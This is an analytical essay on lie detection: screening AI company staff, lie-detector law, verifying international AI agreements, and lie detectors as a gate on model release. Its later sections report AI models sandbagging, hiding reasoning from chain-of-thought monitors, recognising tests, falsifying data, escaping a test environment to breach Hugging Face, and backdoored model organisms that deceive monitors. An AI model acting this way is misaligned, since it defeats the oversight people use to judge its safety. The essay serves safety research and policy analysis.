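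The same method could deter whistleblowers at an AI company. In a November 2026 article carried by The Indian Express, Reuters cited five people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI employees had warned their leaders for years about weak security. If a company asked its staff under polygraph whether they had ever discussed its security with outsiders, sources like these would have to admit it, lie, or refuse to answer.

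Greater accuracy would make this problem worse, because a better lie detector would identify more whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may also be easier to deter than spies, because a spy may gain a fortune, while someone who reports a safety problem usually gains only the satisfaction of having done so. A test could therefore deter whistleblowers even if it is too weak to deter spies.

It would help if a company agreed with its staff, or with a regulator, that examiners may ask about stolen files but not about contact with officials or journalists. The medication questions at Sandia and the reported questions about Patel suggest that examiners or their superiors will sometimes want to go beyond such limits. A full recording of each examination, like those the Energy Department began to require in 2006, would let an outsider check whether the examiners had kept to them.

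### How an algorithm affects accusations

A lie detector can also change the behaviour of the people who use it. *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) studied this with an algorithm that was right about 67% of the time.

1. They recruited 986 people online to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend. Writers earned a bonus of £2 if a reader believed the false one. After discarding poor entries, the researchers had 1,536 statements.
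2. They trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to tell the true statements from the false ones, and always tested it on statements it had not learned from. It caught 81% of the lies but wrongly flagged 47% of the true statements.
3. They asked 2,040 other people to read one statement each and decide whether to accuse the writer of lying. Readers earned £0.50 for a correct judgement, and an accusation cost the writer £2. The readers knew that half of all the statements were lies.

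The researchers divided the readers into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another saw the algorithm's verdict automatically. A third group could buy the verdict for £0.05. The last group could ask to buy it, but everyone who asked learned that it was unavailable and got their money back.

The table gives results for the first three groups, with the counts worked out from the published percentages.

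| Group | Accusations | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 (19%) | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 155 (30%) | 94 | 61 |
| Readers could buy the verdict | 162 (32%) | 83 | 79 |

Without the algorithm, people made far fewer accusations than there were lies. Von Schenk and colleagues think that people usually hold back because a false accusation harms both the accused and the accuser, and that an algorithm may make accusers feel less responsible.

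Only 31% of readers in the third group bought the algorithm's verdict, but those who did usually followed it. They accused the writer 85% of the time when the verdict was "lie" and 6% of the time when it was "true". Readers who were shown the verdict without asking for it followed a "lie" verdict only 40% of the time. Overall, 58% of buyers accused the writer, compared with 20% of those in the same group who didn't buy.

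Most of the increase in accusations among buyers seems to come from the verdict itself, rather than from buyers being more suspicious to begin with. People who asked for the verdict but didn't get it made accusations 28% of the time, against 21% for those who didn't ask, and the difference was not statistically significant.

When all readers saw the algorithm's verdict, correct accusations more than doubled, wrong ones barely rose, and readers judged 56% of statements correctly, which was better than chance. When readers had to pay to see the verdict, so few did that their overall accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing.

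A company that chooses to pay for a lie detector is more like the readers who bought the verdict than those who were shown it without asking. Liars would also be much rarer among its staff than the 50% in the experiment, so a much larger share of the people it flagged would be honest. But a manager who accuses a colleague of theft risks much more than a stranger whose accusation costs somebody £2, and may be more careful.

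### Why AI companies might want to test staff

AI companies have reason to worry about insiders. The Indian Express reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of taking thousands of confidential pages about the company's AI work on China's behalf.

In a more recent case, which has not yet gone to trial, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. He is charged with using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said the allegations seemed wholly out of character.

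Prosecutors have also alleged that the engineer, a Saudi citizen, was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI project there. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they say agents arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. In November, however, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, and that his trial should start in January 2027.

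OpenAI says it identified the employee it believed responsible by examining the recorder, which it had found two days after the alleged installation. A polygraph test when he joined in July 2025 could not have covered something that allegedly happened 14 months later. If the examination had left several suspects, the company could have considered a concealed information test, since at first few innocent people would have known where the recorder was or that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper. Such a test was no longer an option once the authorities published these details.

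Limiting access is a more dependable protection than screening. According to the Reuters report, anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Such controls limit what a dishonest employee can take, even one who lies well, without putting honest colleagues under suspicion.

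The US government has offered to help AI companies vet their staff. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing companies on securing the most advanced models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the memorandum lists help with "personnel vetting" as one option. Such vetting could mean background checks, polygraphs or both.

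Companies may find vetting more attractive when the alternative is to exclude people altogether. About a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. A foreign researcher might prefer even an unreliable test to a ban, but she would still need a way to challenge a false alarm.

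### What the law allows

Private AI companies in the United States generally cannot screen staff with polygraphs as the CIA does, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts private employers' use of lie detectors. The Act exempts federal, state and local governments as employers, so it does not protect FBI staff. A private employer may still ask an employee to take a polygraph during an investigation of a specific loss, such as a theft, if she had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects her, but it cannot dismiss her on the result alone. Such specific-incident tests have better scientific support than screening.

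The Congressional Research Service lists exemptions that let the federal government test employees of certain contractors, including those whose duties involve access to Top Secret information. If AI companies take on more classified work, the government could test some of their researchers even though the companies could not.

State laws can be stricter. Massachusetts forbids employers to give employees or job applicants a lie detector test, or to request one. *AI Hiring Tools As Lie Detectors* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the ban covers any device or written examination that an examiner uses to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or assess honesty. Because the definition depends on a test's purpose, the ban would also cover a more accurate detector. Victims can claim at least $500 per violation and three times any lost wages, and repeat offenders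 can go to prison.

A lawsuit filed on 19 November 2026 will test whether this law covers AI software. The plaintiff, who applied for a job at Best Buy in Massachusetts, alleges that the retailer's interview provider, Talview, used facial recognition, behavioural monitoring and speech analysis to judge whether applicants were truthful. According to the complaint, Talview advertises "99.9% Fraud Detection".

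Some of the software features described in the complaint check an applicant's identity or whether someone is giving them answers. A court might decide that these checks are ordinary protection against cheating, not a lie detector test. The claim looks stronger for any software that judges honesty from an applicant's speech or behaviour. Talview is the only defendant, but the complaint treats it as acting on employers' behalf, so a win for the plaintiff could expose Talview's customers to similar claims. Crowell & Moring note that many other states have lie detector laws.

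Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Lying is not an emotion, so the ban does not obviously apply to software that looks for lies in what an employee writes. It probably does apply to software that looks for fear or guilt in an employee's face or voice and treats it as a sign of lying.

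## Could lie detection verify an agreement on AI?

Lie detection could give treaty inspectors leads, but it could not establish that a country was keeping an agreement. In theory, even a mediocre detector works very well if inspectors test 20 people at one site and all of them know about a violation, but a state that wanted to cheat would make sure that few of them knew.

### Why inspectors would need to question people

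Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find, count and monitor. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

Research on algorithms can need far less equipment. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

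*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. The United States and China would lead the coalition, though the researchers accept that the political will does not exist yet. The draft restricts research as well as chips, because each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before.

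The draft also bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A team could therefore legally own eight H100s without being monitored. To catch the team doing banned research, inspectors would have to learn what it was using the chips for, and its members are the people most likely to know.

Some research is harder to hide because it needs more chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to build a leading model eventually has to run large experiments. There are also fairly few people to question. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers.

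That advantage may not last. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts. Inspectors could question the AI systems instead, but the state would control their training and could use a copy of the detector to teach them to evade it.

### What researchers have proposed

Existing proposals rely much more on interviews than on lie detectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. They want the interviews held in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in related fields, and the researcher's home country could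 oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But a researcher is less likely to report her own government if one of its officials is in the room.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use devices in or around the chips. The other three depend mainly on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The researchers are unsure how well interviews would work, because this depends on whether accomplices can lie without getting caught. More reliable lie detection could help, but because it could be abused, they do not recommend developing it.

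In 2026, Scher proposed sponsoring research into lie detection and adding it to interviews with officials and high-risk researchers, meaning those whose skills or current work would make banned research relatively easy. Scher acknowledges that the evidence for polygraph screening is weak and gives lie detection a low priority. In an informal ranking of eight ways to deal with covert projects, whistleblowers come first, interviews fourth and lie detection seventh, ahead only of sting operations.

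The interviews have precedents in arms control. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. According to Scher and colleagues, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors may also interview operators when they look for undeclared nuclear material.

However, an AI agreement would have to grant the right to record people's heart rates during questioning separately from the right to question them. States might not use that right even if they had it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, but none has ever done so.

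### Twenty interviews at one site

Suppose inspectors visit a laboratory and ask 20 employees, one at a time, whether the laboratory has done any banned research since the agreement took effect. Suppose also that the inspectors' lie detector flags 50% of lies and 5% of truthful answers (both figures are invented).

A single alarm would mean little. Even if everyone is honest, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will set off the detector. The inspectors therefore treat the site as suspicious only if they get at least five alarms. If the results are independent and each interviewee has the same chance r of setting off an alarm, then

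P(at least 5 alarms) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 20. At a compliant site, r is 0.05, and the inspectors flag the site about 0.3% of the time. If all 20 employees are lying, r is 0.50, and the inspectors flag the site about 99% of the time. Pooling the results works well because a compliant site produces one alarm on average, while one where all 20 are lying produces ten.

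This makes flagging a site far more reliable than flagging a person. If 1 site in 100 were breaking the rules and everyone interviewed at those sites lied, about 80% of the flagged sites would be breaking the rules.

But a secret project might involve only a few of the 20. The others would answer honestly, and the detector would flag them at the usual 5% rate.

| Interviewees who are lying | Chance of at least 5 alarms |
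|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 99% |

The inspectors could lower the threshold to two alarms. They would then flag a site with two liars 61% of the time, but they would also flag 26% of compliant sites.

Inspectors might also fail to interview anyone who knows about a secret project. If 5 of a laboratory's 500 employees know about it and the inspectors pick 20 at random, there is an 81% chance that they interview nobody who knows. None of the interviewees would then be lying about it, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing.

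The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one person to the next, but the interviewees may share an examiner, an interpreter and a fear of their own government. Suppose the false positive rate is about 2% on nine visits out of ten, but rises to 30% on the tenth because something has frightened the whole staff. The average is still 5%, but the inspectors would wrongly flag about 8% of compliant sites instead of 0.3%, or about 23 sites in 300 instead of one. Interviewing more people at each site would not solve this, because the same fear would affect them too.

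Finally, the state could coach its staff. About half of the coached volunteers in the main polygraph experiment beat the test, and a government could offer much better training. If all 20 employees were lying and coaching cut the sensitivity to 0.25, the inspectors would flag the site 59% of the time. At a sensitivity of 0.10, they would flag it only 4% of the time. If the state combined coaching with secrecy, so that only five of the 20 were lying, a sensitivity of 0.25 would already reduce the chance of flagging the site to about 4%.

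### How states would respond

A state planning to cheat would have a strong reason to limit who knows. It could give most of the staff a cover story, so that an engineer sincerely believes she is working on an approved medical model. But people who can't discuss their work with colleagues make slower progress, so testing might hold back a secret project even if it never caught anyone.

The state could also influence who gets interviewed by leaving people off the staff list or sending impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking identities against publications and social media, asking questions that someone in the job should be able to answer, and comparing the size of the team with what the work normally requires. An impostor could also tell the inspectors about the deception. Lie detectors would also let the state test its own staff first and send only those who can lie and pass.

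If a site failed the test, the state would probably call the detector unreliable whether or not the state was cheating, and could cite the National Research Council in support. Other countries could therefore learn almost nothing from its protest.

Under the draft treaty, credible information about dangerous activity can lead to a challenge inspection, but only if an Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. A disputed lie detector result seems unlikely to persuade a government to allow one.

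The inspecting country might also cheat by inventing alarms to get into a rival's laboratory or to justify leaving the agreement. In the example where all 20 employees lie, five genuine alarms multiply the odds of a violation by almost 400. But if other countries think there is a 1% chance that the inspectors would fabricate such a result at a compliant site, the announcement should multiply the odds by only about 80. If they think the chance is 10%, the multiplier falls to about 10. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate detector adds little unless other countries also trust the inspectors.

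An interviewer can also misreport what an employee said, but other countries could check the report against a recording. They cannot check a lie detector result this way, because a recording of the test does not show whether she believed her answers.

### Who would own and calibrate the detector?

Neither side would be comfortable with a detector the other controlled. The inspected country might suspect that the detector was rigged, or that it collected information unrelated to the agreement. An examiner who learned which engineers had debts or resented their government could pass their names to a spy agency.

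Random inspections could reduce this distrust. For monitoring devices in data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner of the site check a random sample for hidden functions. The two countries could similarly build a batch of lie detectors to a shared design, take apart a random sample and use the rest.

A state with its own copy of a lie detector could defeat it more easily, by using the copy to coach staff and find out which responses count against them. Baker and colleagues recognise a similar trade-off for verification tools in general, and suggest publishing some details while keeping others secret. This compromise would work badly for a lie detector, because if the inspectors kept the scoring rule secret, the inspected country could not check whether they had rigged the test.

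Calibration would be another source of conflict. The countries would need to agree on error rates for the people inspectors would test, such as Chinese engineers answering in Mandarin with an official listening. They could run a joint trial in which neutral organisers asked some volunteers from each country to hide a secret. But this would have the same weakness as polygraph studies that use mock crimes, and the countries could manipulate it. A state could tell its honest volunteers to make themselves anxious. The organisers would then have to raise the threshold for flagging a lie to avoid false alarms, and more of the state's liars would pass the real inspections.

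A concealed information test avoids much of the argument about calibration, because both sides can work out its false positive rate in advance. Suppose an intelligence agency has learned the code name of a secret project, and inspectors read it to each of 20 employees along with four invented names. If all 20 are innocent, there is only about a 1% chance that nine or more will react most strongly to the real name, provided no name stands out for some other reason.

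This is probably the most defensible use of lie detection in an agreement, but inspectors would rarely have a suitable secret to ask about. The suspected state would also learn from the list that its rival might have the name, which could expose a spy.

Countries might trust a neutral organisation more than a rival to run any of these tests, but Baker and colleagues point out that it could take longer to set up and be less effective. They mention one compromise, a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

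### Testing leaders on their public claims

Inspectors could test a few leaders on one precise claim instead of testing thousands of researchers. A prime minister might state publicly that her government has no undeclared AI data centre, then she and two of her ministers could repeat the statement while being tested. Leaders are more likely than a randomly chosen engineer to know the truth, and a clear question avoids some of the ambiguity of screening. Scher argues that better lie detection would make public statements more credible, and leaders' statements matter most.

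But three people are too few for pooling to work well. The detector from the earlier example would raise at least one alarm 88% of the time if all three were lying, but 14% of the time if all three were honest. Requiring at least two alarms would cut the false alarm rate to 0.7%, but would catch three liars only half the time.

Leaders would also have access to the best coaching. They could avoid learning about a secret project by having a trusted subordinate run it. Or they could choose a claim that was true but misleading, such as one that left out a data centre the government rented abroad. Even an honest answer would cover only what they knew on the day of the test.

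Many honest leaders would refuse a test because they know military secrets unrelated to AI, so a refusal would be little evidence of dishonesty. A public false alarm could also destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. Testing leaders therefore looks worse than testing staff, even though leaders can be asked a better question.

Scher suggests that leaders could also commit themselves by publicly declaring secret AI projects a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered the work. The director of the CIA set a precedent in 1973 by ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration makes it easier for subordinates to refuse or report an illegal order, though it doesn't prove that the leader is sincere.

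### What a detector adds to an interview

An interview can produce evidence even from someone who doesn't know anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees what their employer has declared about their work. An engineer might notice, for example, that the declared training run used far fewer chips than the one she worked on. People who build data centres, supply equipment or handle the accounts may notice similar discrepancies. A lie detector would add little in these cases, because the witness is telling the truth.

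A private interview also gives people who know about a violation a chance to report it. Suppose five of the 20 interviewees know, and each has a 5% chance of telling the inspectors. If their decisions are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one speaks up. That is slightly higher than the 18% chance of five alarms from the detector, and a witness can also say where the chips are. The 5% is invented, and a state would try to staff a secret project with people much less likely to talk.

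Baker and colleagues propose some protection for such witnesses. A state would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the state could not tell who had reported something.

Better lie detectors could defeat this protection. The state could test employees when they returned and ask whether they had told the inspectors about a violation. A government willing to punish innocent people could punish everyone the test flagged. The draft treaty forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but a government already breaking the agreement might ignore that ban too. Research into lie detection could therefore weaken the method that Scher ranks first while improving the one ranked seventh. This is a strong reason to share Baker and colleagues' caution, even for someone who cares only about verifying the agreement.

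The detector would still have some value. With the error rates used here, an alarm makes the odds that an interviewee is lying ten times higher, which could help inspectors decide whom to question again or which records to request. People might also admit more when they expect a test, as offenders on probation seem to. But nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the extra interview, and an engineer whose own government could imprison her for talking to inspectors has more to fear from that government than from a failed test.

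Negotiators should therefore put private interviews and witness protection ahead of lie detectors. If a state would allow 20 private interviews without a detector but only a few supervised ones with it, the inspectors should choose the private interviews.

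## What if a model's release depended on a lie detector?

A pass would be good evidence of honesty if the detector worked on that model and the developer had only one attempt. Neither condition is likely to hold without outside rules. Detectors do badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and a developer that controls the test can repeat it, adjust it, or retrain the model until the model passes.

### How a test would enter the decision

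A developer or outside auditor would question the model shortly before release, score its answers with a detector and compare the result with a threshold. The questions might cover past actions ("Did you use any system outside the test environment?"), effort ("Did you try your best on the biology questions?") or aims ("Do you have a goal you have not told us about?").

Developers can often check what a model did by reading its logs. It is harder to check whether the model tried its best, but developers can reduce sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) by training the model on correct answers. FAR.AI's deception team mentions this method in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, but considers it unclear whether anything similar exists for tests of a model's aims. A release decision would therefore rely on the lie detector most for judging the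 model's aims, where the detector's verdict is hardest to check.

A failed test could block release automatically, or the result could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety case. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would detect any dangerous ability that written reasoning makes possible.

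### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability level in an area such as cybersecurity. This rule depends on models making an honest effort when tested, because OpenAI could underrate a model that hid an ability and release it with weaker safeguards. The framework nevertheless treats sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, only as a research category.

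OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several honesty tests of the model, which OpenAI released that September. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misreported it four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. Neither test covers hidden aims.

OpenAI also uses detectors that read activations, but as alarms while models are running. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and refer suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the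 computing cost of the work it covers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

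By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes judging whether all the protections together are sufficient, rather than setting a pass mark on a lie detector. The company had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic also assesses its models using evidence from outside formal tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic had earlier called Claude Mythos its "best-aligned model" while saying that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related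 risk of any model it had released. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, so a higher honesty score than the previous model is not enough to justify release.

### What one pass is worth

When an agency screens thousands of employees, the base rate is the share who are lying. A tester with a single model has to use a prior probability instead, which is her estimate, before the test, of how likely the model is to be deceptive. She can base it on how the developer trained the model and how earlier models behaved, but other well-informed people might reasonably choose a very different figure.

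Suppose the prior is 10%, a deceptive model fails the test 90% of the time (s = 0.90), and an honest one fails 10% of the time (f = 0.10). After one pass,

P(deceptive) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 1.2%

A failure would raise the probability to 50%, so the developer could fairly argue that the model was as likely to be honest as not. These estimates depend heavily on the prior. Someone who started at 1% would put the probability at only 8% after a failure, while someone who started at 50% would still put it at 10% after a pass.

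Now suppose the developer can run the test up to n times and needs to pass only once. With a prior of p,

P(deceptive) = p(1 − sⁿ) / (p(1 − sⁿ) + (1 − p)(1 − fⁿ))

If the attempts are independent, a deceptive model has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five, and an honest model is almost certain to pass at least one. The table shows how much the value of a pass depends on what else the regulator knows.

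| What the regulator knows | Probability that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| It passed the only test | 1.2% |
| It passed at least once in five independent tests | 4.4% |
| It failed four independent tests, then passed the fifth | 98.8% |
| It passed, but deceptive models pass as often as honest ones | 10% |

A developer whose model failed four times before passing could truthfully announce that the model had passed within five attempts. Based on that announcement alone, the regulator would estimate the probability of deception at 4.4%, compared with 98.8% if it saw the full record.

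If deceptive models have learned to evade the detector, a pass is no evidence of honesty. If the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a deceptive model would evade the detector completely, one pass lowers the probability of deception to 3.3%, compared with 1.2% if evasion were impossible. Even if the detector were otherwise perfect, a pass could not lower the probability below about 2%.

Whether a 1.2% chance of deception is low enough depends on the stakes. If releasing an honest model brings a benefit of B and releasing a deceptive one does harm of H, release is worthwhile on average only if H/B is less than the odds that the model is honest. Those odds are 81 to 1 if the model passes a single test, but 22 to 1 if it passes within five attempts.

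### Why asking again adds little

Treating the answers as independent is generous, because twenty answers from one model all come from the same weights, the numbers set by training. If a detector misses the lie once, it will probably miss it again. Inspectors who interview 20 employees have 20 separate people who might give something away. Asking a model repeatedly averages out random variation in its answers, but it doesn't help if the detector consistently misses that kind of lie.

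If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the average score over n answers is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 2. If the errors were identical, five passes would leave the probability of deception at 1.2%, the same as one pass. If they were independent, five passes would lower it to about 0.0002%. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence would be far too confident.

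The error rates in this calculation are per model, not per reply, so an auditor would need about 140 unrelated deceptive models to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. Cooney and colleagues had 13 model organisms, built from two closely related models.

### How a developer could get a pass

A developer gains most of the benefit of releasing a model, while much of the harm would fall on others. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, it has reason to release a model even when the harm could be ten times what the public should accept. It can also make the model more likely to pass the lie detector test without falsifying anything.

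The developer can choose the detector after seeing the results. If ten detectors each catch 90% of deceptive models and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass a given deceptive model.

The developer can also raise the score needed to flag a model and say that it wants to avoid false alarms. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive models follow bell curves of equal width. Flagging 1% of honest models instead of 10% would cut the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 59%. A model that passed would then have a 4.4% chance of being deceptive, the same as one that passed within five attempts at the original threshold.

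A developer would have similar freedom in choosing the questions. It could ask whether the model intends to harm users when the real worry is that the model underperformed on a cybersecurity test.

Retraining after a failure is harder to judge, because it may be what a responsible developer should do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model, during limited internal use, failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, and then restored limited access.

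But retraining can also hide a problem. In the earlier example, a failed test leaves a 50% chance that the model is deceptive. Suppose retraining a deceptive model has a 60% chance of making it honest, a 20% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of teaching it to evade the detector. If the model then passes, the probability that it is deceptive is about 13%, higher than before the first test. A regulator who saw only the second result would estimate that probability at 1.2%.

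### Why written reasoning has become less reliable

Chain-of-thought monitors have done better than other detectors on lies that come from training, but they depend on models writing down the relevant reasoning. Earlier evidence about this was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. OpenAI had also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone.

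Results for Astra weaken both findings. OpenAI gave models problems and told them how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the correct answer, so a monitor reading the chain of thought could not have learned how Astra reached it.

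Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can manage without written reasoning may also have grown about tenfold. That makes the first part of Schulz's safety case harder to establish, and Astra's control over its reasoning weakens the second part.

When OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion, Astra's chains of thought still revealed less than Sol's, mainly because they were shorter and more often almost empty. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was long. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not intend the model to write out its reasoning less often.

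When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on tests without getting caught, it could evade even monitors designed to detect this. Telling it that a monitor was reading its reasoning was sometimes enough to make it write less, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In a test where Astra had to sabotage OpenAI's systems, it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had access to its actions as well as its reasoning. Actions are less helpful for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

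OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond chains of thought. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But the monitor judged the models' written reasoning, so a model that revealed less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Tests that look only at actions avoid this problem. On very difficult hacking tasks, for example, Sol attacked a forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

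OpenAI says it will not let monitorability fall past a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This nearly makes release depend on a detector, but it requires the detector to keep working rather than the model to pass it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it knows it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days in settings designed to tempt it to deceive. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

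A model can recognise a test without being deceptive, just as an honest exam candidate knows she is sitting an exam. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. After OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI could exclude only the runs in which the models wrote down their awareness.

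Models can also misjudge what a test rewards. OpenAI says a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. In some scenarios, models reasoned so elaborately about grading that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test.

In principle, an auditor could ask a model after a test whether it would have acted differently in normal use, then use a lie detector to check whether its answer was a lie. But the detector would have to work on a model that knows it is being questioned, and the model could be sincere but wrong about how it would behave.

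### The case for reading activations

FAR.AI's deception team argues that detectors reading a model's activations are more promising than monitors reading its text. To deceive strategically, the model has to keep its story consistent across many situations, so it probably needs an internal representation of the truth it is hiding. A probe can look for that representation even if the text shows no sign of deception.

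The team built three model organisms to show how monitors that read text can fail.

- One gave accurate safety judgements except when it read a transcript in which it had itself helped with bioweapons. It always declared those transcripts safe, although nothing labelled them as its own.
- Another wrote code that worked only for the one test case it had seen, then argued that this was acceptable. It persuaded a weaker monitor, even though the team had warned the monitor about this trick.
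- A third always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and denied having this goal unless the user gave a password.

A simple probe has no goals of its own, so a model can't persuade it or collude with it. The team also expects ordinary reinforcement learning to put less pressure on activations than on text. It argues that suppressing the internal representations a model already relies on tends to make the model less capable. In its experiments, the team found surprisingly little sign of models learning to evade probes in this kind of training.

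A lie-detection probe may pick up the wrong representation, and the simplest probes can find only certain kinds. A newly trained probe also lacks the broad knowledge that language models used as monitors can apply to unfamiliar cases. The team accepts these limits and thinks it would be risky to release an untrusted model based on lie detection alone.

The team also acknowledges that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked "Are you misaligned?". It might then answer without representing the truth it was supposed to be hiding, so the probe would have nothing to detect. A release test based on direct questions about the model's aims would be especially vulnerable to this problem.

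### What auditors gain from access

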